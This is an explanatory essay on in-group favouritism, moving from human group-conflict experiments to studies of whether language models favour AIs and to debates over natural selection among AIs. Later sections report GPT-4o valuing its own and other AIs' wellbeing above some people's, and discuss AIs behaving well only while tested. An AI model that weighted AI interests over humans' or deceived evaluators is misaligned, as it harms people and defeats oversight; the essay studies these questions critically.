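Putting a token into either pool costs the player one unit compared with keeping it, and the player's companions gain the same amount whichever pool it goes into. The only reason to prefer the between-group pool is that it hurts the other side. If all six players keep their tokens, each ends up with 20 units. If they all put everything into the within-group pool, each ends up with 30. If they all put everything into the between-group pool, the gains and losses cancel out and each ends up with nothing.

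Halevy and colleagues found that players contributed almost entirely to the within-group pool. When the members of each group could talk beforehand, they gave more to that pool but did no more harm. People did contribute to the harmful pool in the older game, where it was the only one available. Much of what looked like hostility there was apparently a wish to help their own group.

According to De Dreu and colleagues, more than 20 experiments with this game in the United States, Europe and the Middle East have produced a similar pattern. People regularly give to the harmless pool. They give less to the harmful pool, and though that amount varies more between studies, it isn't always close to zero.

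In *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, Ori Weisel had 144 students in Jerusalem play Halevy's game and a second version in which they could help the other group as well as their own. Half played each version first. People who had already had the chance to help the outsiders were more reluctant to harm them afterwards. Experiments in which people can affect outsiders only by harming them may therefore make people seem more hostile than they would be if they had other options, though conflicts rarely start with a chance to help.

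### Harm without a threat

Fear of retaliation might also explain the low level of harm in Halevy's game, because each group could hurt the other. In *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015) put 144 students into groups of three and let some groups harm another group that could not strike back.

In each of six rounds, members of these groups had 30 units, which they could keep or invest in three projects. Project A doubled the investment and shared it equally among the three members. Project B gave the group the same return, but took one unit from the victims for each unit invested. Project C destroyed the investment and took one unit from the victims, so it benefited nobody.

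On average, people put about 9 units into A, 5 into B and 1 into C. Harmful projects therefore received more than a third of what people didn't keep. This is much more harm than Halevy and colleagues found, and the victims had done nothing to provoke it.

Since A and B cost the same and benefited the group equally, some people may have chosen between them without caring about the victims. Cacault and colleagues asked participants for their reasons. Of the 33 who had used B, 17 said they wanted to harm the other group, and most of those 17 also mentioned benefiting their own. Another six thought B was the safest or most profitable choice, and three saw no difference between A and B. Of the 44 who had used A, 13 said they wanted to help their group without harming the other.

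People were therefore fairly willing to harm outsiders when it cost nothing extra, but much less willing to pay for harm alone. Project C received about a thirtieth of their money, and 30 of the 48 people who could use it never did. But a few people chose it repeatedly and said they meant to do harm, so pure hostility does exist.

Cacault and colleagues also compared these groups with groups that had only Project A. Total investment was 21% higher in groups that could do harm, and the gap grew in later rounds, when cooperation usually breaks down. They interpret this as support for the theory that aggression helps to keep cooperation going. The support is modest, because the difference over all six rounds was not quite statistically significant at the usual level, and some of the extra money went into Project C, which gave the group nothing. The harmful projects also drew money away from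 Project A, so aggression partly replaced the help people were giving their own group.

### What makes people more hostile

Fear is one of the clearest causes of hostility towards outsiders. De Dreu and colleagues describe experiments by Mifune and others in which members of small groups could strike first at another group, and did so more out of fear of an attack than out of spite. In other experiments, people were more willing to punish outsiders they believed were a threat. People also tend to help their own group more when under threat, so help for the group and harm to outsiders can rise together, as the theory of parochial altruism predicts.

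Fear can start a conflict that neither group wants, even if neither hates the other at first. If each group expects the other to attack, either may strike first to protect its own members, and that attack confirms what the other group feared.

People also attack for gain, not just in self-defence. In another kind of game, one group can invest in taking a second group's money, and the second group can invest in protecting it. De Dreu and colleagues report that groups attack more readily when their members have gone through a bonding ritual together or can punish one another for not contributing. Rituals and punishments of this kind also help groups cooperate for harmless ends.

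Insecurity also encourages attacks. In one set of these games, the experimenters put any uninvested money at risk of being randomly destroyed. People felt more stressed, and their attacks became stronger and more successful. The risk of keeping money can't fully explain this change. It would give even a calm player more reason to attack, but it should also have led people to invest more in defence, and it didn't.

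Rivalry between groups and approval within them can add to hostility towards outsiders. Research on male football fans found that those with more testosterone were more generous to fellow supporters and more likely to reject a rival fan's offer to split money, even a fair one. A fan who rejects a fair offer gives up his own money to deny the rival his. The researchers measured testosterone but did not change it, so it may not be the cause. People also reward members of their group who are aggressive towards outsiders and tend to choose them as leaders, so someone may harm an outsider for the sake of their standing in the group.

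Moral disagreement may be a stronger cause of hostility than rivalry. In 2015 Weisel and Böhm used Halevy's game and a version of it with football fans and supporters of political parties. People were generally reluctant to harm outsiders, even when the groups were real, unless the groups stood for opposing moral values. Greater enmity between other groups appeared mainly as a refusal to help. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a review of minimal-group experiments which found that leading people to see the other group as immoral increases their bias.

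People can ignore outsiders they see as merely different, but may feel a duty to stop those they see as evil. Even people who care about right and wrong can feel this kind of hostility, and strong moral feeling may make it worse.

A kind disposition doesn't always widen a person's concern. De Dreu and colleagues found that generally cooperative people are more likely to favour their own group, and sometimes prefer this to an option that would benefit everyone. But in experiments De Dreu published with other colleagues in 2018, cooperative people favoured their own group only when this didn't harm outsiders, while more selfish people did so either way. Corr and colleagues found no link between disposition and favouring one's own group, so the relationship may depend on the game used in the experiment.

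### Oxytocin and its replication problems

Researchers could only measure oxytocin in wild chimpanzees, but they can give it to people as a nasal spray and test whether it changes how those people treat insiders and outsiders.

De Dreu and colleagues reported three such experiments in 2010. The participants were men, and neither they nor the people running the sessions knew who had received oxytocin or a placebo. In the first, the men played Halevy's game. Those who had taken oxytocin gave more to the within-group pool but no more to the between-group pool, so the hormone seemed to increase help for the group without increasing harm to outsiders.

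In the other two experiments, the men decided whether to cooperate with a rival group, and the researchers varied what was at stake. When the rivals could do serious damage by refusing to cooperate, men who had taken oxytocin were more likely to refuse first. Oxytocin had no such effect when the reason to refuse was that their own group could profit by exploiting the rivals. De Dreu and colleagues concluded that the hormone promotes defensive aggression but not unprovoked attacks, and called this a "tend and defend" response.

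Later work complicates that distinction. In their 2022 review, De Dreu and colleagues cite an experiment in which oxytocin made groups more inclined to join in attacking another group for gain. They attribute this to stronger ties within the group. They may be right, but if oxytocin can promote attack as well as defence, the original theory needs revising.

A larger problem is that many findings about oxytocin sprays have not held up. Interest in the sprays grew after a 2005 experiment in which oxytocin appeared to make people more trusting with money. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated that experiment with 677 participants, several times as many as in the original, and found no overall effect on trust. Ernst Fehr, who worked on the original study, also worked on the new one.

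The early literature probably looked stronger than it was because some results went unpublished. In 2016 Anthony Lane and colleagues at a Belgian university reviewed all eight of their laboratory's oxytocin studies, which had 453 participants in total. Most of the results had not been what they expected, but only one of their five published papers reported no effect. If other laboratories did the same, readers saw the successes and few of the failures. Scientists also disagree about how much of the hormone gets from the nose to the brain.

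These failures concern trust and other social behaviour, so they don't refute the 2010 experiments. But those experiments used the same method on fairly small groups of men, and they are too weak to support the claim that one chemical ties care for insiders to hostility towards outsiders. Even if their results are right, the first experiment found that the chemical increased care for insiders but not hostility towards outsiders.

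### Does conflict make people kinder to their own?

If Sumner was right that war with outsiders brings peace within a group, people should help their own group more during a conflict. Antonio Silva and Ruth Mace tested this in Northern Ireland, where decades of violence between Catholics and Protestants have killed more than 3,500 people.

In May 2012 researchers went from door to door in two Belfast neighbourhoods. They paid people £5 in five coins for answering a questionnaire, then showed each person a collection box for one of three causes, chosen at random. These were a Catholic primary school, a Protestant primary school and the charity Save the Children. People could donate any of the coins and did not know that the donation was part of an experiment.

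That December, Belfast City Council voted to fly the Union flag on 18 days a year instead of every day. Protestants held demonstrations, and riots spread across the city. Silva and Mace sent their team back in January 2013, during the riots, and again in May and June. The team recorded 228 decisions in total, with 49 before the riots, 77 during them and 102 afterwards.

*Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* reports that people gave about £1.03 less during the riots than before. Gifts to schools of the donor's own religion fell by about £1.23, then rose by about £1.04 after the riots. Conflict therefore seemed to reduce help for insiders as well as outsiders.

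The fall in gifts to people's own schools is uncertain. The 49 decisions from before the riots were split among three recipients, leaving few for each, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of £2.58 to a rise of 11p. The team also visited the same neighbourhoods each time but may not have reached the same people. When they kept count, only 8% of the doors they tried led to a completed questionnaire, and people willing to open the door to a stranger during a riot may be unusual.

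Donating to a primary school is also a poor test of parochial altruism, because the theory is mainly about people who risk their lives in a fight, and the coins would not help anyone to win. Silva and Mace acknowledge that a threat may increase only the kinds of help that deal with it, such as joining an army during an invasion. The results count against the claim that conflict makes people kinder to their own group in general.

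They also found that people who felt more threatened by the other religion gave about 97p less to its schools, but no less to their own schools or to the charity. In an earlier study, people in areas with more conflict gave less to the other side's schools and were less likely to post a lost letter addressed to the other side. Neither study found that people facing more threat or conflict were more generous to their own side, so the clearest effect of threat in Belfast was to reduce kindness to outsiders.

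*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), by Michal Bauer and colleagues, reviewed nearly 20 studies of people who had lived through wars, which together drew on surveys and experiments in more than 40 countries. People more severely affected by war violence tended to cooperate more afterwards. They were more active in local groups and often more generous in experimental games, in some cases years later.

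Most of these studies compare people who experienced more violence with people who experienced less. Fighters don't choose victims at random, and they might have targeted people who were already active in their communities. Bauer and colleagues argued that this was unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the pattern appeared in very different wars, including some where the violence was fairly indiscriminate. People who died or fled are also missing from the data. The review still makes it hard to argue that war generally destroys cooperation.

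It is less clear whether the extra cooperation is parochial. Many of the studies did not distinguish between helping insiders and helping outsiders. Silva and Mace criticise some for using anonymous neighbours, who might or might not have belonged to the participant's own side. A more careful 2014 study, led by Bauer, tested people in Georgia and Sierra Leone. Those whom war had affected more when they were between about seven and 20 years old were more inclined to share equally with insiders, but not with outsiders.

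Even there, the insiders included children from the same school class, and the outsiders included children from another school, not members of an enemy nation. The result shows that war can narrow the group people treat as equals or sharpen its boundary, but not that war made anyone want to hurt outsiders.

Timing may account for part of the disagreement with the Belfast findings. Silva and Mace measured generosity during the riots, while most of the studies that Bauer and colleagues reviewed took place after the fighting had ended. One exception is a study of Israeli pensioners before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. The pensioners became stricter about fairness during the war, when they were more likely to reject stingy offers and to reward generous ones, but their own opening offers hardly changed. They dealt only with other Israelis, so the study did not test how they treated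 outsiders.

### How far concern can reach

People often cooperate with outsiders, even when they favour insiders. In their study of 17 societies, Romano and colleagues found that people cooperated more with both groups when their reputation was at stake. Yamagishi's reasoning can explain this. If outsiders can also learn how someone behaves and decide whether to deal with that person, being kind to outsiders brings some of the rewards people usually expect only from their own group.

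Contact between groups can also affect how people treat outsiders. In 2020 Salma Mousa published an experiment with Christian footballers in Iraq whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. She randomly assigned them to all-Christian teams or to teams with Muslim players. Those with Muslim team-mates were later more likely to sign up for a mixed team and to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. Six months afterwards, they were still more likely to train with Muslims.

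The change didn't extend much beyond football. Players from mixed teams were hardly more willing than other players to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event.

People also differ in how much group boundaries matter to them. *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* reports a study of more than 11,000 people in six societies, including China and the United States. Participants who identified strongly with humanity as a whole and took an interest in other cultures were more generous and cooperative than others, and they distinguished less between fellow citizens and foreigners. They also gave more to a fund that benefited people all over the world and kept less for themselves.

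Such wide concern is compatible with the finding that almost every nation favours its own, because a national average can show clear favouritism while many individuals show little. Similarly, about half of Blank's participants were mainly fair in an experiment famous for its bias. Distance still matters to most people. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, asked people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies to judge harmful acts. They generally condemned an act less severely if it had happened long ago or far away.

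A few people's care extends well beyond those close to them. In 2017 Kruti Vekaria, Abigail Marsh and colleagues studied people who had given a kidney to a stranger. They offered the donors choices between keeping a sum of money and sharing it with someone else, from a close friend to a person they barely knew. Most people become less willing to share when the other person is less close to them, but the donors' willingness fell much less.

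## Do language models favour their own kind?

People favour their own group even when an experimenter has just invented it. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, and developers usually then train them further to act as assistants or agents. Researchers have tested whether these models also favour their own group, and whether that group consists of AIs.

The experiments measure different things. A model choosing between two advertisements may pick the one in a familiar style without knowing who wrote it. A model dividing points between Group A and Group B may favour the group that shares its label, regardless of who else is in it. A model may give human welfare less weight than AI welfare. Any of these can happen without the others, and only the last bears directly on whether a model's care extends to people. "Prefer" here means only that a model picks one option more often.

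### "We are" and "they are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) prompted 77 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with "We are" or "They are". They collected 1,000 sentences per opening from each model, and a separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

Of the 56 models given only the two opening words, 52 were more positive after "We are" and 50 were more negative after "They are". Across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.93 times as high for "we" as for "they", and the odds of a negative one were 2.15 times as high for "they" as for "we". If 30% of "they" sentences were positive, for example, about 45% of "we" sentences would be.

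Human writing shows the same pattern, with corresponding figures of 1.68 and 1.70 in four collections of web text that developers use for training. Hu and colleagues also trained some of the smaller models further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats, which raised the first figure from 1.86 to 4.61 and the second from 1.83 to 6.50. When they removed the positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the posts before training a small version of GPT-2, its bias stayed close to the original level or fell below it. This is good evidence that the bias comes from the training text. Training on human ratings of a model's answers, which chatbot makers commonly use, tended to reduce the bias.

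The test is a crude measure of loyalty. Firms and clubs often introduce themselves with "We are", so some of the positive tone may come from advertising. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure simplifies a complex phenomenon, and they tested only English. They use "outgroup hostility" to mean a negative tone, and the models had no chance to harm anyone. The "we" in these sentences also usually refers to a group of people, because the models learned from text written by people. The results show that models reproduce the way people write about "us" and "them", but not that models count AIs as "us".

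### Sixty-four simulated pupils

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would act on a group label. They created 64 agents, each with its own profile and memory, and divided them at random into two equal groups. They name only one model, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which ran all the agents unless otherwise stated.

The task was a version of Tajfel's, in which each agent chose one of 13 columns that set how many points two other agents would get. Column 7 treated both equally. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, columns 1 to 6 favoured that recipient.

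Wang and colleagues used three payoff tables, which differed in how much the outsider lost when the insider gained:

| Payoff table | Column 1: insider, outsider | Column 7: insider, outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Double penalty | 12, −21 | 0, 0 |
| Equal penalty | 18, 6 | 12, 12 |
| Half penalty | 19, −14 | −2, −2 |

The agents also divided points between two insiders and between two outsiders, which showed how they chose when group loyalty couldn't matter. In a second version of the experiment, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human, although no people took part. The next table shows the average column the agents chose.

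| Other group | Payoff table | One insider, one outsider | Two insiders | Two outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Double penalty | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.72 |
| Agents | Equal penalty | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.88 |
| Agents | Half penalty | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.47 |
| "Humans" | Double penalty | 6.73 | 6.70 | 6.86 |
| "Humans" | Equal penalty | 6.72 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| "Humans" | Half penalty | 6.95 | 7.05 | 6.94 |

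When both groups were agents, choices between an insider and an outsider were 2.1 to 3.9 columns lower than choices between two insiders, and all three differences were significant at the 1% level. In the equal-penalty table, the average choice was close to column 4, which gives the insider 15 points and the outsider 9. When the other group was supposedly human, no difference exceeded 0.19 columns, and none was significant.

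The double-penalty table gives the clearest evidence of favouritism. The agents' average choice there lies between column 4 (6 points for the insider and −9 for the outsider) and column 5 (4 and −5). They tended to favour the insider even though this left the pair worse off in total. The half-penalty table is harder to interpret because an agent could choose the first column partly for its larger total, which is 5 points compared with −4 in the middle column.

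When Wang and colleagues swapped the rows of the equal-penalty table, so that high columns favoured the insider, the agents' choices shifted towards high columns, so they weren't simply drawn to low-numbered ones. Favouritism between groups of agents grew over repeated trials. The agents wrote notes after each trial and could use them later, so early choices may have reinforced later ones.

Wang and colleagues also found that the favouritism returned when they tampered with the agents' belief that the other group was human.

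### A norm about humans or a familiar experiment?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models absorb a general group bias from human writing, and also learn a separate norm that restrains this bias only while they believe they are dealing with people. This explains why the favouritism disappeared and then returned. It also fits the results of Hu and colleagues, who found a bias that comes from training text and that later training can reduce.

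The choices alone can't show that there are two separate mechanisms, because a model that had learned a single rule, to favour its own group unless the others are human, would choose the same columns. Researchers would have to look inside the model, or change one mechanism without affecting the other, to tell the two explanations apart.

The agents may instead have been imitating Tajfel's famous experiment, whose participants were schoolboys. Wang and colleagues told each agent that it was a pupil at a boarding school, put it in a group with an arbitrary label and gave it a 13-column payoff table. Psychology textbooks describe Tajfel's experiment and its result, so a model that has learned to continue familiar texts could favour its own group because participants in such studies usually do.

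The profile that Wang and colleagues gave the agents also never mentions AI, so in the version without humans, the model may have treated both groups as children. One agent said it chose column 1 because "it rewards my classmate in Group A". This may not be what actually produced the choice, but it fits the role of a pupil. The experiment is therefore evidence of favouritism based on group labels, but much weaker evidence that the agents saw other AIs as their own kind.

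Imitation could also explain the even-handedness towards humans. If a supposed pupil learns that the other group is "human", the situation no longer matches the textbook experiment. The word may also suggest that the study is about how AIs treat people, and developers train models to avoid answers that disadvantage people. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by describing the other group in another unexpected way, perhaps as all adults. If the favouritism disappeared then too, there would be less reason to believe in a special norm about humans. Researchers could also use a task that looks nothing like Tajfel's.

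The agents may also have been acting like people who favour insiders because they expect favours in return. Wang and colleagues told them that their own final outcome depended on how others allocated points to them, and had no condition like Yamagishi's, in which a fixed payment removed this motive.

Even if the agents were imitating people, they treated outsiders worse, and an agent that handled real money the same way would cost outsiders just as much, whatever the cause. But imitation might depend heavily on how closely a real task resembles the experiment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have evidence only from laboratory-style simulations and don't know how far the bias carries over to practical use.

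### Whose writing models choose

In other experiments, models favoured AI-written text even though nobody mentioned groups or told them who wrote it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. They had five models write their own versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen 2.5. Each model then read pairs of texts about the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and chose which to recommend. It saw every pair in both orders, because some models often pick whichever text comes first.

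Models might choose AI-written text because it is better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written what. The table shows how often people and models chose the AI-written version.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
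| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues count a preference for model-written text as bias only to the extent that models show it more than people do. For text by GPT-4, the difference was 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. For film summaries by GPT-3.5, there was essentially no difference.

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, with six judging each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary. The difference for products is so large that a better sample probably wouldn't remove it, but the smaller differences for papers and films are less certain.

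It is also unclear what the models were responding to. Laurito and colleagues suggest that some human writing contains signs of the writer's class, nationality or other background, and that models may mark it down because of familiar social prejudices. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept that the results can be described as a response to a characteristic AI style, without reference to identity. They argue that favouring this style would still be a fault, because style is a poor guide to whether a product is good, and that it would harm people in the same way.

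The distinction does affect who loses out. If models respond to style, a person can gain the advantage by having a model write their advertisement, and an AI that wrote in an unusual style might lose it. Ants similarly accept a stranger that carries the right odour. Laurito and colleagues warn that people who can't or won't pay for AI writing help may end up at a disadvantage.

A model that favoured itself should choose its own text more often than other models choose it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this with data from Laurito and colleagues. For products, models chose AI-written text 78.8% of the time when they had written it themselves and 77.5% of the time when another model had. After adjusting for differences in how appealing each model's text was and how readily each model chose AI text, Żatuchin found that the advantage for a model's own text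 across all three types of item was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

To see how easily chance could produce this advantage, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as each writer's "own" model in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen gave an advantage at least as large. The test had a 97% chance of detecting an advantage of five points, so a large one is unlikely, but the test could easily have missed an advantage of two or three points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and says readers should take this interest into account. The analysis uses public data, so others can check it.

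All five models, by contrast, chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. This suggests a shared preference for AI-written text more than self-preference. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

Research on models that grade text is similarly mixed, as Żatuchin's review shows. Wataoka and colleagues found that models give higher marks to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so this preference can look like self-preference. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues compared answers of equal quality and found that eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, while nine marked them down. Awuni and colleagues, also in 2026, found that models raised the scores of related models by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no model graded its own work.

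Labels can matter here too. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Chae and colleagues in which telling a model that a text was its own changed the score. Style alone can't explain that effect, which is closer to the favouritism by label that Wang and colleagues studied.

### How models weigh human and AI welfare

A model could be indifferent to writing style and group labels and still give human welfare little weight. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such weights from a model's choices. They described two states of the world and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then repeated each question with the options reversed.

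From many such answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Each utility has an average *μ* and a variance *σ*², because models don't always answer the same way. The probability that a model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)]

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

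To compare lives or years of wellbeing, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity *N* on offer and fitted a curve for each group:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Two quantities are worth the same to the model if their utilities are equal. Suppose that *a* is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, and that *b* is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

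The paper reported a rate of roughly ten to one for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024. It also compared years of wellbeing, adjusted for quality of life. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. The paper adds that a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

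This is the most direct evidence that a model might give people less weight than AIs, but the method can make small preferences look enormous. In the example, an error of 0.7 in *b* would double or halve the exchange rate. The model also had no option to rate two lives as equally valuable, so it could appear indifferent only if its answers balanced out over repeated questions. Wang and colleagues' agents could choose an equal split, and usually came close to one when they believed that the other group was human. This difference in the available answers may explain part of the contrast, although GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are also different models.

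Nobody has established that GPT-4o has any wellbeing, so it is also unclear what it was valuing when it chose its "own wellbeing". It may have answered as a fictional AI would. The choices had no consequences for anyone, but they weren't arbitrary. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This makes it more likely that the rankings influence other answers, but it doesn't show that a model would sacrifice a person's welfare for an AI's.

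GPT-4o ranks some people below AIs, but it doesn't rank every AI above every person. It also values lives very differently from one country to another, so a preference for its own kind can't explain the whole pattern. The rankings aren't a sign of hostility, because an exchange rate implies that everyone's welfare has some value.

In a preliminary test, Mazeika and colleagues looked for something closer to kinship. They described outcomes in which AIs that varied in their similarity to the model would be copied, and scored each outcome by multiplying the similarity by the amount of copying. This resembles *r* × *b* in Hamilton's rule, but leaves out the cost to the helper. The models' preferences correlated moderately with these scores, with some correlations above 0.5. The models gave up nothing to get these outcomes, so the test can't show altruism towards similar AIs.

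Training can change a model's stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of American citizens and trained a small version of Llama 3.1 to answer as the assembly did. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on test questions. They didn't report whether the training changed the weight the model gave to human and AI welfare.

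## Would competition among AIs favour loyalty to AIs?

The biases in these experiments come at least partly from text that people wrote. Selection could also shape whom AIs care about, if some AIs spread more than others because of how they treat people and each other. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will favour AIs that cooperate with one another and have little regard for people.

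Natural selection requires individuals to vary, later versions to resemble earlier ones, and some variants to spread faster than others, but it doesn't require DNA. Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three conditions, and to some extent they already do. Companies offer different models, build new ones from old code, data and methods, and drop the ones that lose customers.

He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps to spread its own information, whatever it intends. An AI that made sacrifices for similar AIs and ignored people would count as selfish in this sense, though most biologists would call it an altruist with a narrow in-group. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument, including the prediction that selection will favour AIs that put themselves and others like them first.

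### What people can offer in return

Hendrycks considers the ways helping can evolve and asks whether each would protect people. One is reciprocity, which he thinks will work only while people have something to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, which can do little for them, and AIs far more capable than humans might have as little use for us. Those AIs could still benefit from cooperating with each other.

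But people can have something to offer an AI without being as capable as it is. As long as people own the data centres and decide which models run in them, an AI spreads by satisfying them, even if they do no useful work for it.

Hendrycks doubts that people will keep this control. He expects companies to give AIs bank accounts, authority over other AIs and the power to hire and fire, because companies that refuse will lose to those that don't. He also considers making AIs depend on human wellbeing to function, but thinks they might eventually evolve to escape that dependence. How long reciprocity lasts therefore depends on how capable AIs become and how much control people give up.

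### Are copies of a model like sisters?

Hendrycks argues that kin selection wouldn't lead AIs to help humans, because keeping humans alive doesn't spread an AI's information. His conclusion follows from Hamilton's rule, which says that altruism is favoured when the ratio of cost to benefit is smaller than relatedness. However, he states the rule backwards, writing that the ratio must be greater than relatedness. Taken literally, his version would favour helping humans, because any positive ratio is greater than a relatedness of zero.

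By contrast, copies of the same model can be fully related. Suppose ten models are equally common and all copies of each are identical. Two copies of the same model match with probability 1, and two random AIs match with probability 0.1, so relatedness between copies is (1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 1, compared with ¾ for full ant sisters. A running copy also resembles a sterile worker because it usually leaves no copies of its own, and the developer starts new ones from a stored file. Selection could favour a copy that gave up everything for the others, provided that this led the developer to run more of them.

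The same calculation is less favourable to loyalty between different models. If they share nothing, they match with a probability of 0, and their relatedness is (0 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about −0.11. Real models share training data and methods, which would raise this figure, but kin selection still gives an AI little reason to help a rival. Hendrycks writes that AIs will have far more kinship with one another than with us. But that doesn't make them allies, just as belonging to the same species didn't protect the chimpanzees at Ngogo. In an appendix, he accepts that an AI may do better to compete with another whose information differs from its own. Kin selection therefore predicts loyalty to copies rather than to AIs in general, and it doesn't predict loyalty to humans in either case.

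Even copies of the same model may work against each other. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", which can include its memory, tools and instructions. Two agents can run on the same model and have different objectives. If a buyer and a seller each use such an agent, and the seller's agent accepts a low price to help the buyer's agent, the seller loses money and has a reason to switch to another model. The market may therefore select against loyalty between copies where customers can detect it.

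### Groups, generations and defeat

Hendrycks also expects selection between groups to make AIs kind to each other and hostile to people. He cites chimpanzees as an example, though bonobos are a counterexample. More specifically, he claims that groups of AIs will outcompete groups that include humans unless the humans add something of value.

In Choi and Bowles's model, selection of this kind depends on groups, generations, inheritance and defeat. It isn't obvious what would correspond to these among AIs.

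The most visible competition today is between companies, which contain both people and AIs. This competition should favour AIs that work well with their own company's staff and customers, so the division between in-group and outsiders would fall between companies rather than between AIs and humans. Automation could change this by leaving fewer people in each company.

A generation might be a new release of a model. Later models then inherit partly by exact copying and partly by taking on improvements that earlier models learned, which animals largely can't do. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which compares biological evolution with AI development, calls the inheritance of learned improvements "Lamarckian" evolution and separates it from selection among existing variants. Companies also borrow from rivals, which would weaken selection between them, as migration does in Choi and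 Bowles's model.

Defeat is also less final. A company can retire a model, keep the file and bring it back later, and a company that falls behind can copy the winner's methods instead of disappearing.

One project has deliberately built some of these features. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, an online arena in which investors hold tokens linked to AI agents. When an agent's tokens reach a set total value, it produces two new agents, and agents that perform badly are eliminated. Spore.fun therefore has generations, inheritance and defeat. But the agents' success depends on human investors, who also vote on the offspring's traits, and groups of agents don't fight each other.

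### Breeding or life in the wild

Hendrycks's critics mainly dispute whether investors' votes and developers' choices count as natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three minimal conditions, but reply that dog breeding meets them too and has mostly produced animals that are gentle with people. Breeders don't breed from dogs that attack people, so aggression is a disadvantage. Selection tends to produce selfish, domineering animals when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

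Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI systems were still domesticated when they wrote, because people decided which models to develop and release. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself.

They also object to how Hendrycks uses the word "selfish". The genes of cocker spaniels have spread because people like floppy ears. One could call those genes selfish manipulators of human breeders, but that doesn't make the dogs selfish. Similarly, an AI can spread its information by being helpful. Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish when it automates someone's job without knowing the person exists. By that standard a power loom would be selfish too, so we can't tell from the label whom the AI favours.

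Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to attack, and armies may want lethal AIs. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, adds that even a hostile state wouldn't want a weapon that turned on its makers. That reassurance applies mainly to the makers. Buyers usually want an AI that serves them, not one that cares equally about all humans. Selection by buyers could therefore produce parochial AIs whose in-group is their owner.

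### Do breeders have a free choice?

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues that companies can seldom choose freely because they must match their rivals, and that a developer who selects against selfishness may lose to one who doesn't. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development already happens by natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation and nuclear power, both of which became safer despite competition. Passengers avoid dangerous airlines. Security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements and helped bankrupt the airline Pan Am. Hendrycks also uses aviation, but as an argument for regulation. American regulators must approve each aircraft design, and he cites a 95% fall in deaths on commercial flights in the United States over 20 years. The example supports the idea that people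 can select for safety in a technology, but it doesn't show that customers would do so without regulators. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI has more uses than an aircraft and is harder to understand.

Deception is a harder problem for breeders. An AI that recognises a test could behave well until the test ends. Hendrycks compares this with Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

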